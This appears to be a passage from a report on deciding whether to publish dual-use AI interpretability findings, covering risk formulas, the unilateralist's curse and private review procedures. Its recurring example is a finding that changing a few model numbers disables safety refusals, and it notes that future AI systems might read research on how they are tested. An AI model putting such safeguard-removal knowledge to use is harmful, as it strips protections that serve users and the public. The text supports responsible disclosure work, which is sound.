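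Defenders, too, might have found the result on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that some defenders are large technology companies, which employ many researchers and are the most likely to make the discovery independently. A frontier developer with its own interpretability team may therefore learn less from an outsider's paper than a small developer would. Publication can also alert defenders to a problem, which is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows about the one being published. By 2024 it was already known that fine-tuning could undo safety training, so the refusal paper was more useful as an explanation than as a warning.

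Shevlane and Dafoe's remaining factors concern the fix: how many more people will work on one after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The first favoured publishing the refusal paper, which prompted a good deal of follow-up work. The second favoured it less, because the weakness lies in how safety training shapes a model and no small change removes it. The third depends on how people obtain the model. When a developer improves a closed model on its own servers, every user gets the improvement at once, but an attacker can keep the old copy of an open-weight model.

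Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to assess the whole line of research a paper belongs to. Critics of OpenAI's caution had argued that GPT-2's text was too hard to direct to be useful for disinformation, but later models soon began to remove that limitation. Later work could likewise extend a steering method that works on only one small model today. But this advice is hard to apply to interpretability, where almost any result could contribute to something dangerous if enough people build on it.

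### Why rules from computer security may not fit

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2's release borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for reporting a software flaw to its maker before telling the public. Its critics replied with other arguments from that field: attackers will build their own tools anyway, defenders need to study the attack, and secrecy gives poor protection.

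Shevlane and Dafoe object that these arguments depend on conditions particular to software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, so withholding it gives little protection. Other fields lack some or all of these conditions. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have been even worse, because centrifuge designs do not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

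"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will damage security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The main reason it gives is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. For instance, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can hardly stop recognising one another by voice.

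This reason applies only partly to interpretability, because many of the field's dangerous findings concern flaws in the model itself. The owner of a closed model can repair a flaw for everyone, as with a website, but a repair to a downloaded model reaches only people who choose to replace their copy, which is closer to the master-key problem. Computer security offers little guidance on insights into how models learn, since these are not flaws. So the general warning against borrowing rules from a single field seems right for interpretability, even where the argument about social habits does not apply.

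Authors in neighbouring fields still justify publication in much the same way. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the answers of AI search tools, gives three reasons for publishing: companies already sell such manipulation, the measurements should help defenders more than manipulators, and without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The paper withholds the templates for generating content. Its study of the market provides evidence for the first reason, but the second is the authors' own judgement. An interpretability researcher can use the first reason only if other methods already let people do what the finding would enable. The refusal case suggests also asking how much easier the new method is.

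### A simple model of the choice

The formula below is this report's own simplification, and all the numbers are invented. It compares publishing a finding with sharing it privately:

gain from publishing = (S_pub − S_priv) − a(1 − r)H

S_pub is the safety benefit if the researcher publishes, and S_priv is the benefit if only a few selected people receive the finding. The chance that someone uses the finding to cause harm after publication is a. The chance that they would have found it anyway is r, so 1 − r is the share of the risk that publication adds. H is the harm they would do.

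Suppose that the safety benefit is 10 with publication and 6 with private sharing, that a is 0.2 and that H is 50. Publication then adds 4 units of benefit, and the result depends on r:

| r | Extra harm expected from publishing | Gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | +2 |

The researcher should share the finding privately if r = 0.5 and publish it if r = 0.8. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about what strangers would have discovered.

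The decision also depends on what r includes. Suppose a researcher gets 0.8 by adding a 0.5 chance that the harmful users would find the result through their own work and a 0.3 chance that they would get it only from another laboratory's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude the 0.3, which lowers r to 0.5 and reverses the decision.

The kind of finding gives some guidance on the other terms. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan rate foundational insights as the riskiest because they can lead to major changes in how people design or train models. They consider probes less risky, and they see very little risk in work that adds evidence for an earlier finding, such as one more circuit. They also list benefits that belong in S_pub. Publication lets people without connections join the field, gives researchers credit they need for their careers, and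 makes them check their work more carefully because others will examine it.

### Irreversibility, rare disasters and waiting

Publication is irreversible, but a researcher who shares a finding privately can still publish it later. The formula ignores this difference and treats both choices as final. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that even if every copy of a published finding disappeared from the internet, someone might remember the method and rebuild it.

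This difference gives waiting a value of its own. With the same numbers, the researcher might think r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. The average gain from publishing at once is then half of −1 plus half of +2, or +0.5, so publishing is better than withholding under the formula. But if a few months of private sharing would reveal which value is right, the researcher could wait and publish only if r turned out to be 0.8. The average gain would rise to +1, minus the loss from the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.5.

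Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) note in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that a delayed or coordinated release may allow time to build defences, as is common in computer security. Those defences would lower H in the formula. But waiting helps only if someone uses the time to investigate the risk or prepare a defence. Otherwise the researcher accepts the drawbacks of delay and still faces the same decision at the end of it.

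A single figure for H also leaves out how unevenly harm may be distributed. Suppose harmful adoption usually causes 10 units of harm, but one time in a hundred causes 4,010. The average is still 50, and with r = 0.5 the gain from publishing is still −1. But publication now leads to the large harm only once in a thousand cases. A researcher who published 100 such findings would have about a 90% chance of never causing it. In that case, their average gain would be about +3 per paper, and they would probably conclude, wrongly, that publishing was a good policy.

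Hobbhahn and Chan make the same point without the numbers, arguing that five harmless minor publications are no reason to expect a major one to be safe. They add that benefits are also heavy-tailed, with a few findings accounting for most of the total. Their example is superposition, the way networks store more concepts than they have neurons. A breakthrough there might make language models much easier to interpret, but might also cut the computing they need by a factor of ten. Rare outcomes could therefore account for most of both the benefit and the harm, and their size is very hard to estimate in advance.

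The formula makes private sharing look safer than it is, because it assumes that nothing leaks. It also uses the same r for all harmful users, although an expert and a hobbyist differ greatly in what they could find unaided. It is most useful for finding which estimate a disagreement depends on.

### The case for publishing nearly everything

The essay by Hobbhahn and Chan, posted in April 2023, includes signed opinions from several researchers. Richard Ngo thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He ranked its risks very low among things to worry about, so he suspected that objectors were following a moral rule against contributing to any harm when they should have been estimating consequences. He was sceptical of applying new rules of that kind to such complicated decisions. One can accept his ranking and still think that a particular paper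 should not appear, because a risk that deserves little of a community's attention overall may still be the most important thing about one finding.

A commenter argued more specifically that because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, even a modest boost to interpretability should improve its relative progress. Hobbhahn and Chan draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, because most people who read a widely circulated machine learning paper will care more about capabilities than safety. The answer depends on how much each group can do with the result, as well as on the size of each group.

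Neel Nanda, one of the supervisors of the later refusal project, thought that getting good at interpretability was crucial for AI safety, that researchers were still bad at it, and that progress would require a large field, including academics who are excited about capabilities. He therefore considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He worried about direct effects, naming induction heads as an example, but thought that indirect effects, such as drawing in people who later improve models, were too hard to trace and that worrying about them would paralyse researchers. He was especially keen to reassure newcomers, since someone's first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous advance.

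An effect can be hard to trace and still be large. To assess direct effects, Nanda proposed asking whether a result would help a capabilities researcher in a way that does not also improve understanding. It is unclear whether this test would have stopped publication of the induction-heads paper, which greatly improved understanding and also motivated H3. The test is more useful for identifying work with almost no safety value than for deciding what to do with a finding that is valuable for both safety and capabilities.

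Nanda's later admission that he had misjudged the demand for models without refusals changed one of his premises, but not his support for publication.

Hobbhahn gave another argument for openness in his 2022 post *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, using an analogy from biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous to study it creates a definite threat and may not lead to a vaccine, whereas a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses protects people without creating a new threat. He likened general interpretability tools to the broad vaccine. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, the model's developers can act on that immediately, but they would need to do more work to use the same information to build a stronger model. He also thought developers could improve capabilities by trial and error, but probably could not make advanced AI safe without understanding it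 in detail.

Hobbhahn made exceptions for narrower findings. Understanding one phenomenon very well might give defenders almost no advantage, and he worried about cases where researchers learn enough to improve a model without learning why the improvement works. His example was Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise. Hobbhahn thought the work might eventually help someone speed up training, though he still considered publication the right decision. Nanda replied that this kind of work worried him least because it analysed toy models far from the frontier. The refusal direction also fits the argument badly, because an attacker could use it immediately, while defenders had to develop countermeasures first.

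### Whether risky work is worth doing at all

Stephen Casper and Nanda both thought that choosing a project matters more than deciding whether to publish the results. Casper wrote that it may often be good to avoid work that is too risky to publish, because even unpublished work can lead to misuse and copying. Nanda argued that a researcher who produces something harmful to publish would probably have done better to choose a project with a clearer safety benefit.

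This assumes that researchers can recognise dangerous projects in advance. The refusal team could not have known what they would find, because they had set out to do something else. Nanda conceded that the danger can be hard to predict. The safest projects may also not be enough. If nobody can detect deception reliably without learning things that would also help to build stronger models, avoiding all risky work means giving up on reliable detection. Casper allowed for exceptions, and said that people who do risky work should not stand to profit from it. His advice is useful to someone planning a year's research, but not to someone who already has the finding.

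Casper also questioned whether interpretability deserved this much scrutiny, since basic research on machine learning raises the same worries. He mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. It came out of safety research and was already changing the world in 2023, while people still argued about whether it had been good.

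### Whether success would make publication dangerous

Lucius Bushnaq, a contributor to the 2023 essay, thought that anyone who could reliably detect deception could probably also build far better models, and that interpretability had done little for capabilities so far largely because it was still very bad. A commenter who agreed compared the field to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into one part that produces reactors and another that produces bombs. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help safety more, and thought people would often find out only years after publication.

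Nate Soares reached a similar conclusion in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, also from the spring of 2023. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to matter for safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first, so they would have to start working privately before finding them. He favoured free sharing within a closed community. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should first target open capabilities research, which he considered a much bigger problem.

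One commenter on Soares's post challenged the assumption that interpretability advances through a few great insights. If progress consists largely of better software, it depends on thousands of people using the tools, complaining about them and making small corrections, as happened with the open libraries that most AI researchers now use. Secrecy would prevent most of that. The commenter preferred a world in which capabilities arrive six months sooner but everyone can look inside their models. Another commenter worried that if only cautious people slow down or stop sharing, the fastest progress will come from teams that see no danger. Neither reply rebuts Soares's warning about a finding that is a single powerful insight, which a reader can use without any software.

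The harder problem for Soares is that his policy requires researchers to notice they are approaching a dangerous insight before they publish it. If Bushnaq's side is right about how long the consequences take to appear, they may well notice too late. Current evidence suggests the field has not reached that point. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that existing methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour, far short of the understanding Bushnaq had in mind. By his reasoning, most interpretability papers are still fairly harmless and fairly unhelpful. The exceptions are narrow findings such as the refusal direction, which gave people control over one behaviour without anything close to a full understanding of the model.

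Some people in the alignment community would keep almost all ideas about AI among trusted alignment researchers. They argue that a public idea will usually help capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities research has far more people and money and alignment is the harder problem. They also object to repeating ideas that are already public, because repetition brings them to more people, and to publishing small contributions, because these add up.

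The point about repetition is sound, and is essentially Bostrom's attention hazard. But the position assumes that researchers can share findings privately, and independent researchers often have no trusted group to share with. If they keep a finding to themselves, nobody else can use it to make models safer. In the worked example, S_priv would then fall from 6 to 0, and the gain from publishing at r = 0.5 would rise from −1 to +5. Supporters of strict secrecy would answer that 50 is far too low a figure for H, because they fear human extinction. Their case rests mainly on this higher estimate of H and on the assumption that an ordinary interpretability paper makes a real difference to the outcome.

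### Whether dual use justifies restricting the field

Barez and colleagues accept that interpretability is inherently dual-use but deny that this justifies restricting the research. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence. Openness also lets independent researchers examine results, repeat them, and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They conclude that dual use calls for responsible deployment and evaluation.

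Shevlane and Dafoe's examples weaken the historical part of this argument. Knowledge can help both sides but help one much more, as with uranium enrichment. The argument from scrutiny is stronger, particularly in a field where later work has overturned or corrected several prominent results. A small private group is less likely to notice that a finding is wrong, and a developer may build a safeguard on it. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that secrecy can give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Independent researchers would be among the first to lose access.

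Barez and colleagues object to restricting the field as a whole, but in the same section they advise withholding some analyses of safety-critical behaviours. A researcher can therefore agree completely with their objection and still keep a particular finding private.

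## Private review before release

A researcher who decides alone whether to publish a finding relies on a single estimate of its benefits and dangers, which can easily be wrong. Private reviewers can check that estimate and may notice a risk the author missed. Review also helps with a problem that arises when several people have the same finding and each decides alone whether to publish it.

### The unilateralist's curse

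When several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each acts if they judge that it would do more good than harm, the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. The most favourable of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They compare it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one of their invented cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

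The arithmetic is simple. If N people hold the same harmful finding, and each wrongly judges it safe with independent probability p, then each holds back with probability 1 − p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

chance that someone releases it = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05, the chance is 5% for one person, 23% for five, and 64% for 20 (N = 20). Nobody in this example is reckless or selfish, and each person is right 95% of the time.

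The value of p depends on how harmful the finding is. In the paper's model, each person's estimate is the true value of releasing the finding plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of judging release to be beneficial, and with four people the chance of release is about 50%. If the true value is −2, each person's chance of making that mistake falls to about 2%, but with 20 people the chance of release is still 37%. The curse therefore matters most when the harm is moderate or hard to estimate, as is usual for dual-use interpretability findings.

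Researchers seldom know how many others have the same result. People who study the same open-weight model with the same tools may well find the same thing, and any co-author can release what a team has found. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

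The unilateralist's curse does not always call for special caution. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. A paper on how to disable a safeguard resembles these cases more than it resembles the drug, because readers can use the method as soon as the paper is online.

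### When reviewers can veto

Requiring approval from several people can produce the opposite error, withholding a harmless finding. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a finding, and each independently approves a harmless one with probability 0.9. A harmless finding is then released with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic reviewer decides for everyone.

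The table compares three rules for a group of five people, each of whom approves 5% of harmful findings and 90% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful finding released | Harmless finding released |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person may release it | 23% | almost 100% |
| At least three must approve | 0.1% | 99% |
| All five must approve | almost 0% | 59% |

A majority vote does nearly as well as the better of the other two rules in each column. Giving every reviewer a veto makes sense only if a wrong release would be so much worse than a wrong refusal that the last fraction of a percent matters.

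The table assumes that people make mistakes independently, which is unlikely in a small field whose members read the same papers and often trained together. Suppose that half of each person's 5% error rate comes from a shared misconception that misleads everyone at once. The chance that at least one of 20 holders releases the harmful finding falls from 64% to about 42%, because their mistakes tend to coincide. But the chance that a majority of five reviewers wrongly approves it rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%. Shared misconceptions therefore make the curse milder but review much less reliable. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, cites work showing that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but voting cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

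A researcher can get more critical advice by choosing reviewers with different training and employers. Armstrong criticises the scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because when challenged they tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own. An interpretability researcher who consults only other interpretability researchers may get similarly sympathetic advice. Someone who works on computer security, or who studies how people misuse AI, is more likely to question the field's shared assumptions.

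### Deliberating, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies for the curse. The most direct is for everyone who could release the finding to share their evidence and reasoning. This may resolve the disagreement, but they may not know about one another. If the finding itself is the hazard, sharing the evidence also spreads it, and each reviewer a researcher consults is another person who could release it.

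The second remedy requires no communication. Each person assumes that their estimate of the finding's value is the highest in the group, and lowers it accordingly. In the paper's example, findings are neutral on average, and their true values vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. If only one person can release a finding, they should do so if they estimate its value to be above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each person if two people can release it, and to 1 if four can.

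A researcher can apply the same idea without figures by asking why nobody else has published the result. Others may have found it and decided not to publish it, which would be a reason to reconsider. But interpretability is a young field, so it is quite possible that nobody else has looked.

Under the third remedy, people keep their own opinions but follow the group's decision. They might defer to an existing institution, such as a journal that screens papers for dangerous content, or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, a researcher can imagine one among the people able to release the finding, and publish only if most of them would agree. In 1974, American microbiologists went further and agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference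 of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

These remedies all discourage people from acting against the majority, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour such a rule, because many advances came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against Bostrom and colleagues. The most difficult example for the remedies is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, because most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted to keep them secret.

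Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also suggest that scholars in past centuries deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Modern scientists win prizes for being original and first, so they probably don't need that push. An imagined vote could also include people affected by the decision as well as those able to make it, and many outsiders might have supported Ellsberg.

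Who gets a vote matters just as much in interpretability. A panel made up only of a company's staff would be a poor judge of a finding that embarrasses the company. But outsiders cannot assess a dangerous finding without knowing what it is, as Bostrom and colleagues point out in their 2013 version, and telling all of them would amount to publishing it. They propose imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew. A small panel that includes someone with no stake in the model is more practical, and gives the researcher a real opinion to compare with the imagined ones.

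### Conjecture's written policy

The most detailed public example of a review procedure comes from Conjecture, an AI safety company whose staff expected to come across ways of making AI more capable while they worked on alignment. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), dated 29 July, divides information into three levels:

- Secret information may go only to named individuals.
- Private information may go to members of particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organisation.
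- Public information may go to anyone, although staff should still use discretion.

The rules apply mainly to whole projects, because individual ideas are hard to track. Every secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more freely. An appointed coordinator, initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every project and settles doubtful cases. To add someone to a secret project, a member consults the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides.

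Conjecture's policy makes it much easier to start a project as secret than to release it later. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret by default. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private, and every member must agree again before it becomes public, with approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. When Conjecture posted the policy, it was still recruiting these outsiders and named four well-known alignment researchers as examples of people it might ask.

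The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how strict this last step is. Suppose a harmless project has five members and the company consults five outsiders. All the members and at least four of the outsiders must approve. If all ten people judge independently and each approves harmless work 90% of the time, the project becomes public only about 54% of the time. In practice the members would discuss the project and probably agree more often than that. Conjecture also deliberately accepted some excess caution because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

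The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Its examples are code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster, and the fact that Conjecture is using or even considering a known technique of this kind. It explicitly excludes information that would only damage the company's reputation. The policy would cover an insight like the one behind the H3 architecture if it led to faster training. It would apparently not cover the refusal direction, because removing a safeguard does not make a model more capable. Anyone who adapts the policy for interpretability would need to extend it to cover findings that weaken safeguards.

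Early readers raised several objections. One worried about the rules for making a project less secret and thought the coordinator would become a bottleneck. A person with great power over a project but little daily contact with it tends to slow it down, and this reader could imagine a team finishing two months late because nobody was available to approve sharing the work with colleagues. Another complained that the document explains the procedure but, apart from a short list of examples, gives little help in deciding whether an idea is dangerous. This gap is serious because a coordinator with no stated criteria can only apply personal judgement.

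Other critics doubted that the policy would last, because Conjecture's leaders could change it at any time and Leahy had earlier helped found EleutherAI, a group that did its research in public. Employees have less freedom, because Conjecture asks them to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeat the rules and dismisses anyone who deliberately breaks them. The coordinator decides whether a violation was deliberate, unless the coordinator is the person accused.

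Conjecture still has the text on its website, where it also appears as Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, but the company may no longer follow it. Its research has changed direction since 2022, and the policy was meant to be reviewed every quarter, so the text is best treated as a worked example. Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt something similar, but later reported that many had expressed support and none had made a public commitment.

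### Review inside other organisations

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, made non-disclosure the default, so its results stayed internal unless it decided to release them. This default has the most effect on results whose release nobody gets round to discussing. MIRI kept these private, whereas researchers at most universities would have published them.

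Anthropic reportedly treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. This account comes second-hand from a statement quoted in an online discussion, where one participant noted that the details did not seem to be public. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, adds that Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities. It also mentions a DeepMind committee that met every two weeks in 2022 to discuss projects, papers and collaborations.

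All these arrangements are for an organisation's own work. An independent researcher can copy parts of them, but usually cannot submit a paper for review under them.

Wasil and colleagues propose that every leading AI company set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member each from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The members would first read a paper's abstract and skim the relevant parts, which would often be enough to exempt the paper. They would read the remaining papers in full and recommend publishing them, withholding them, or publishing them with some details removed. Each company would decide whether its board's recommendations were binding. Based on how much the leading companies were publishing at the time, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten full reviews at each company. They suggest a time limit, such as two weeks, so that the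 board does not delay research.

They also want researchers to consult the board before a project begins, because restrictions are harder to apply to a finished paper. They acknowledge that the board could waste safety researchers' time, and that a member who knows the company's leaders are keen to publish may be afraid to object. A reviewer from outside the company has less reason to fear objecting. Wasil and colleagues leave open the possibility of an external body eventually running the board, which could make it more useful to independent researchers.

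The proposal is modelled on a practice in biology. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which can review papers and ask scientists to remove sensitive information. In 2011 it examined a study showing how to make the H5N1 flu virus spread through the air between mammals, and recommended leaving out critical details of the method. Leading researchers then voluntarily paused this kind of research for about a year while officials developed new safety standards. *Science* eventually published the paper.

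The board gained time for new safety standards, but its recommendations are not binding. Wasil and colleagues note that some scientists have said they would have published a paper even if the board had advised against it. They also warn that a government agency may lack the expertise to review work well, and think independent organisations may sometimes do better.

### What researchers thought in 2019

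Machine learning researchers were fairly receptive to the idea of review even before ChatGPT's release. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

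In the survey, 59% of those who responded agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should have a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethical implications of publishing. People who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

The same researchers also strongly favoured openness. 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Many evidently saw no conflict between publishing the main idea and withholding something that others could use directly. Such withholding is less reassuring in interpretability because, as with refusal, the main idea may be most of what a reader needs.

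These figures describe opinion in 2019 among people who published at two conferences and chose to answer. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. Zhang and colleagues asked about review by institutions, so the answers do not show how many researchers would ask a stranger to review their work, or accept advice to withhold it.

### What to put in a review request

A request for review works best in two stages, so that people who decline never learn the finding. Suppose a student discovers that changing a few numbers in a popular open-weight chat model makes it stop refusing dangerous requests. Her first message could explain that she has a result about a safeguard in a widely used model, that publishing it might make the safeguard easier to remove, and that she would like about two hours of advice within two weeks. The message does not need to name the model or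 describe the change. She should also ask whether the reviewer can keep the details confidential, since an employee of an AI company may have to report them internally.

If the reviewer agrees, the second message should contain enough for a proper judgement. Wasil and colleagues provide a questionnaire for AI companies, and Conjecture's coordinator asks project leaders a shorter set of questions. Adapted for one researcher with one finding, they suggest the following contents:

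- The claim in a few sentences, the models tested, the main evidence, and the checks that have not been done.
- What the finding would help safety researchers or developers to do.
- A plausible account of how publication could lead to serious harm, including who would cause it and what else they would need.
- What is already public, in what form the new material exists, and who has seen it.
- What would happen if everyone with a similar finding published it.
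- Which benefits would remain if the researcher released only part of the work or shared it with fewer people.
- The researcher's own proposal: what to release, to whom, when and how.

The last item is particularly useful because it gives the reviewer something definite to criticise. A reviewer can answer "Should I publish the paper but leave out the code?" more clearly than "Is this dangerous?". The reviewer may not need the working code or the trained detector to answer, so the researcher can withhold them unless the reviewer asks.

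Wasil and colleagues warn that a questionnaire can create a false sense of safety if people fill it in as a formality after deciding. A researcher should therefore write the request while still willing to change the plan. It also helps to choose the reviewers, and decide how to combine their answers, before asking any of them. Someone who keeps asking until one person approves recreates the unilateralist's curse. If five independent reviewers each wrongly approve a harmful finding 5% of the time, the chance that at least one approves it is 23%.

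Some researchers may hesitate to ask for a private review because a reviewer could publish the idea first. Wasil and colleagues describe a way for a company to protect its scientists' claim to a result it keeps private. The scientists put a timestamped paper in an encrypted repository, with a short statement of why they are withholding it. They release the paper when another team publishes much the same thing, and may also choose to release it after a set period. The physicist Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing the law.

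An independent researcher can get much of this protection by posting a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its file, before contacting a reviewer. The code reveals practically nothing about a full-length paper, but anyone who later receives the paper can check that it matches. This would not guarantee equal credit, because other scientists may cite only the paper that appeared first.

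### What reviewers can and cannot judge

A competent reviewer can often tell whether the evidence supports the claim, whether someone has already published the result, and whether an easier method would do the same damage. The reviewer can also point out details that a reader does not need in order to understand the result. These checks are valuable because many results in the field are never independently replicated.

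Reviewers are much less reliable when they have to predict what other people will do. The refusal project had experienced supervision, but Nanda still underestimated how many people would want models without refusals. An outside reviewer also usually can't tell whether a closed model has the same weakness, or whether its developer has already fixed it. In biology, a sound assessment sometimes requires classified information about who is trying to build weapons, which most scientists never see. A reviewer who lacks equivalent knowledge about AI misuse should say so, and the researcher may then need advice from a government institute or the developer's security staff.

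Reviewers also have their own incentives. They may face blame if they advise publication and harm follows, but rarely if a useful paper never appears. An independent reviewer may therefore be too cautious, while a company employee may feel pressure to approve. Researchers who ask for reasons as well as a verdict can notice either bias. The researcher remains responsible for the decision, and an expert's approval is a weak defence if the expert saw only a summary.

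### Finding a reviewer without contacts

The easiest reviewer to find is usually a supervisor or mentor. Training programmes like the refusal team's give newcomers access to people they might otherwise struggle to reach. A researcher without such contacts can write to the people who wrote the most closely related papers, since they already understand the method. Junior authors may have more time than famous ones. If the finding concerns a safeguard, a security researcher or someone who works for an independent evaluator could provide a second opinion from outside interpretability.

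Cold messages often go unanswered, so it makes sense to send the first, uninformative message to several people and the details only to those who accept. Alignment researchers have discussed making this easier with a public list of trusted people willing to give confidential feedback, and people in biosecurity have suggested a hotline for the same purpose. Either would help newcomers more than another general policy, because their main difficulty is often having nobody to ask.

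Most beginners do not need a formal review. Nanda says an unmentored first project is unlikely to produce a dangerous advance, which is sensible for routine work such as repeating a published experiment or tracing one more circuit in a small model. If every such project needed approval, reviewers would have little time for difficult cases, and newcomers might give up.

Beginners can still produce harmful findings, since a method as simple as the refusal team's is within their reach, and they are less likely to recognise a result that matters. A beginner should therefore ask someone if the work gives readers a usable way to weaken a safeguard in a model that people use, or noticeably improves the training of anything larger than a toy model.

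## Restricted circulation and partial publication

A reviewer who advises against full publication may still favour restricted circulation, in which a few people receive the whole finding, or partial publication, in which anyone can read part of it. A researcher can also combine the two, for example by giving five people a complete method for switching off a safeguard and publishing a one-paragraph summary for everyone else.

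Disclosure schemes often mix restricted circulation with partial publication. The disclosure ladder that Navaie proposes includes redaction, which limits the content, and controlled access, which limits the audience. The difference matters because restricted circulation fails when a recipient shares the findings, while partial publication fails when a reader works out the missing part.

### The ladder of audiences

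In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan list four ways to share a result, in order of increasing effort and readership:

- Private documents go to a small circle of people who would benefit from the work and whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential.
- A post on a specialist forum, such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, is public, but an unusually high share of its readers care about alignment.
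- A paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, is the minimum for recognition in academia, where blog posts rarely count.
- A paper at a leading conference earns the most academic reputation and reaches the widest and most varied readership.

Hobbhahn and Chan argue that most of a project's direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. A private document or a forum post can reach many of these people. A larger audience mainly brings citations and new recruits. These matter a lot to a researcher without an established position but do less to make any particular model safer.

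Three of the four options are public, however. Posting a private document on a forum cannot be undone, and moving from the forum to a conference only changes how many people are likely to notice it. That number is hard to control because a forum post can spread widely. Neel Nanda's work on grokking circulated among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect future AI systems to read public research about how people test them, and doubt that any filter on what the systems read would be completely reliable. A less prominent public venue therefore gives some protection against casual attention, but very little against anyone searching for the work.

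Private documents can also leak by accident. Conjecture warns its staff that Google Docs keeps deleted text in the editing history, so a researcher who deletes a dangerous paragraph from a draft may still reveal that paragraph when sharing the draft. Conjecture recommends sending view-only copies to named people instead of a link that anyone can open.

### A community closed to outsiders

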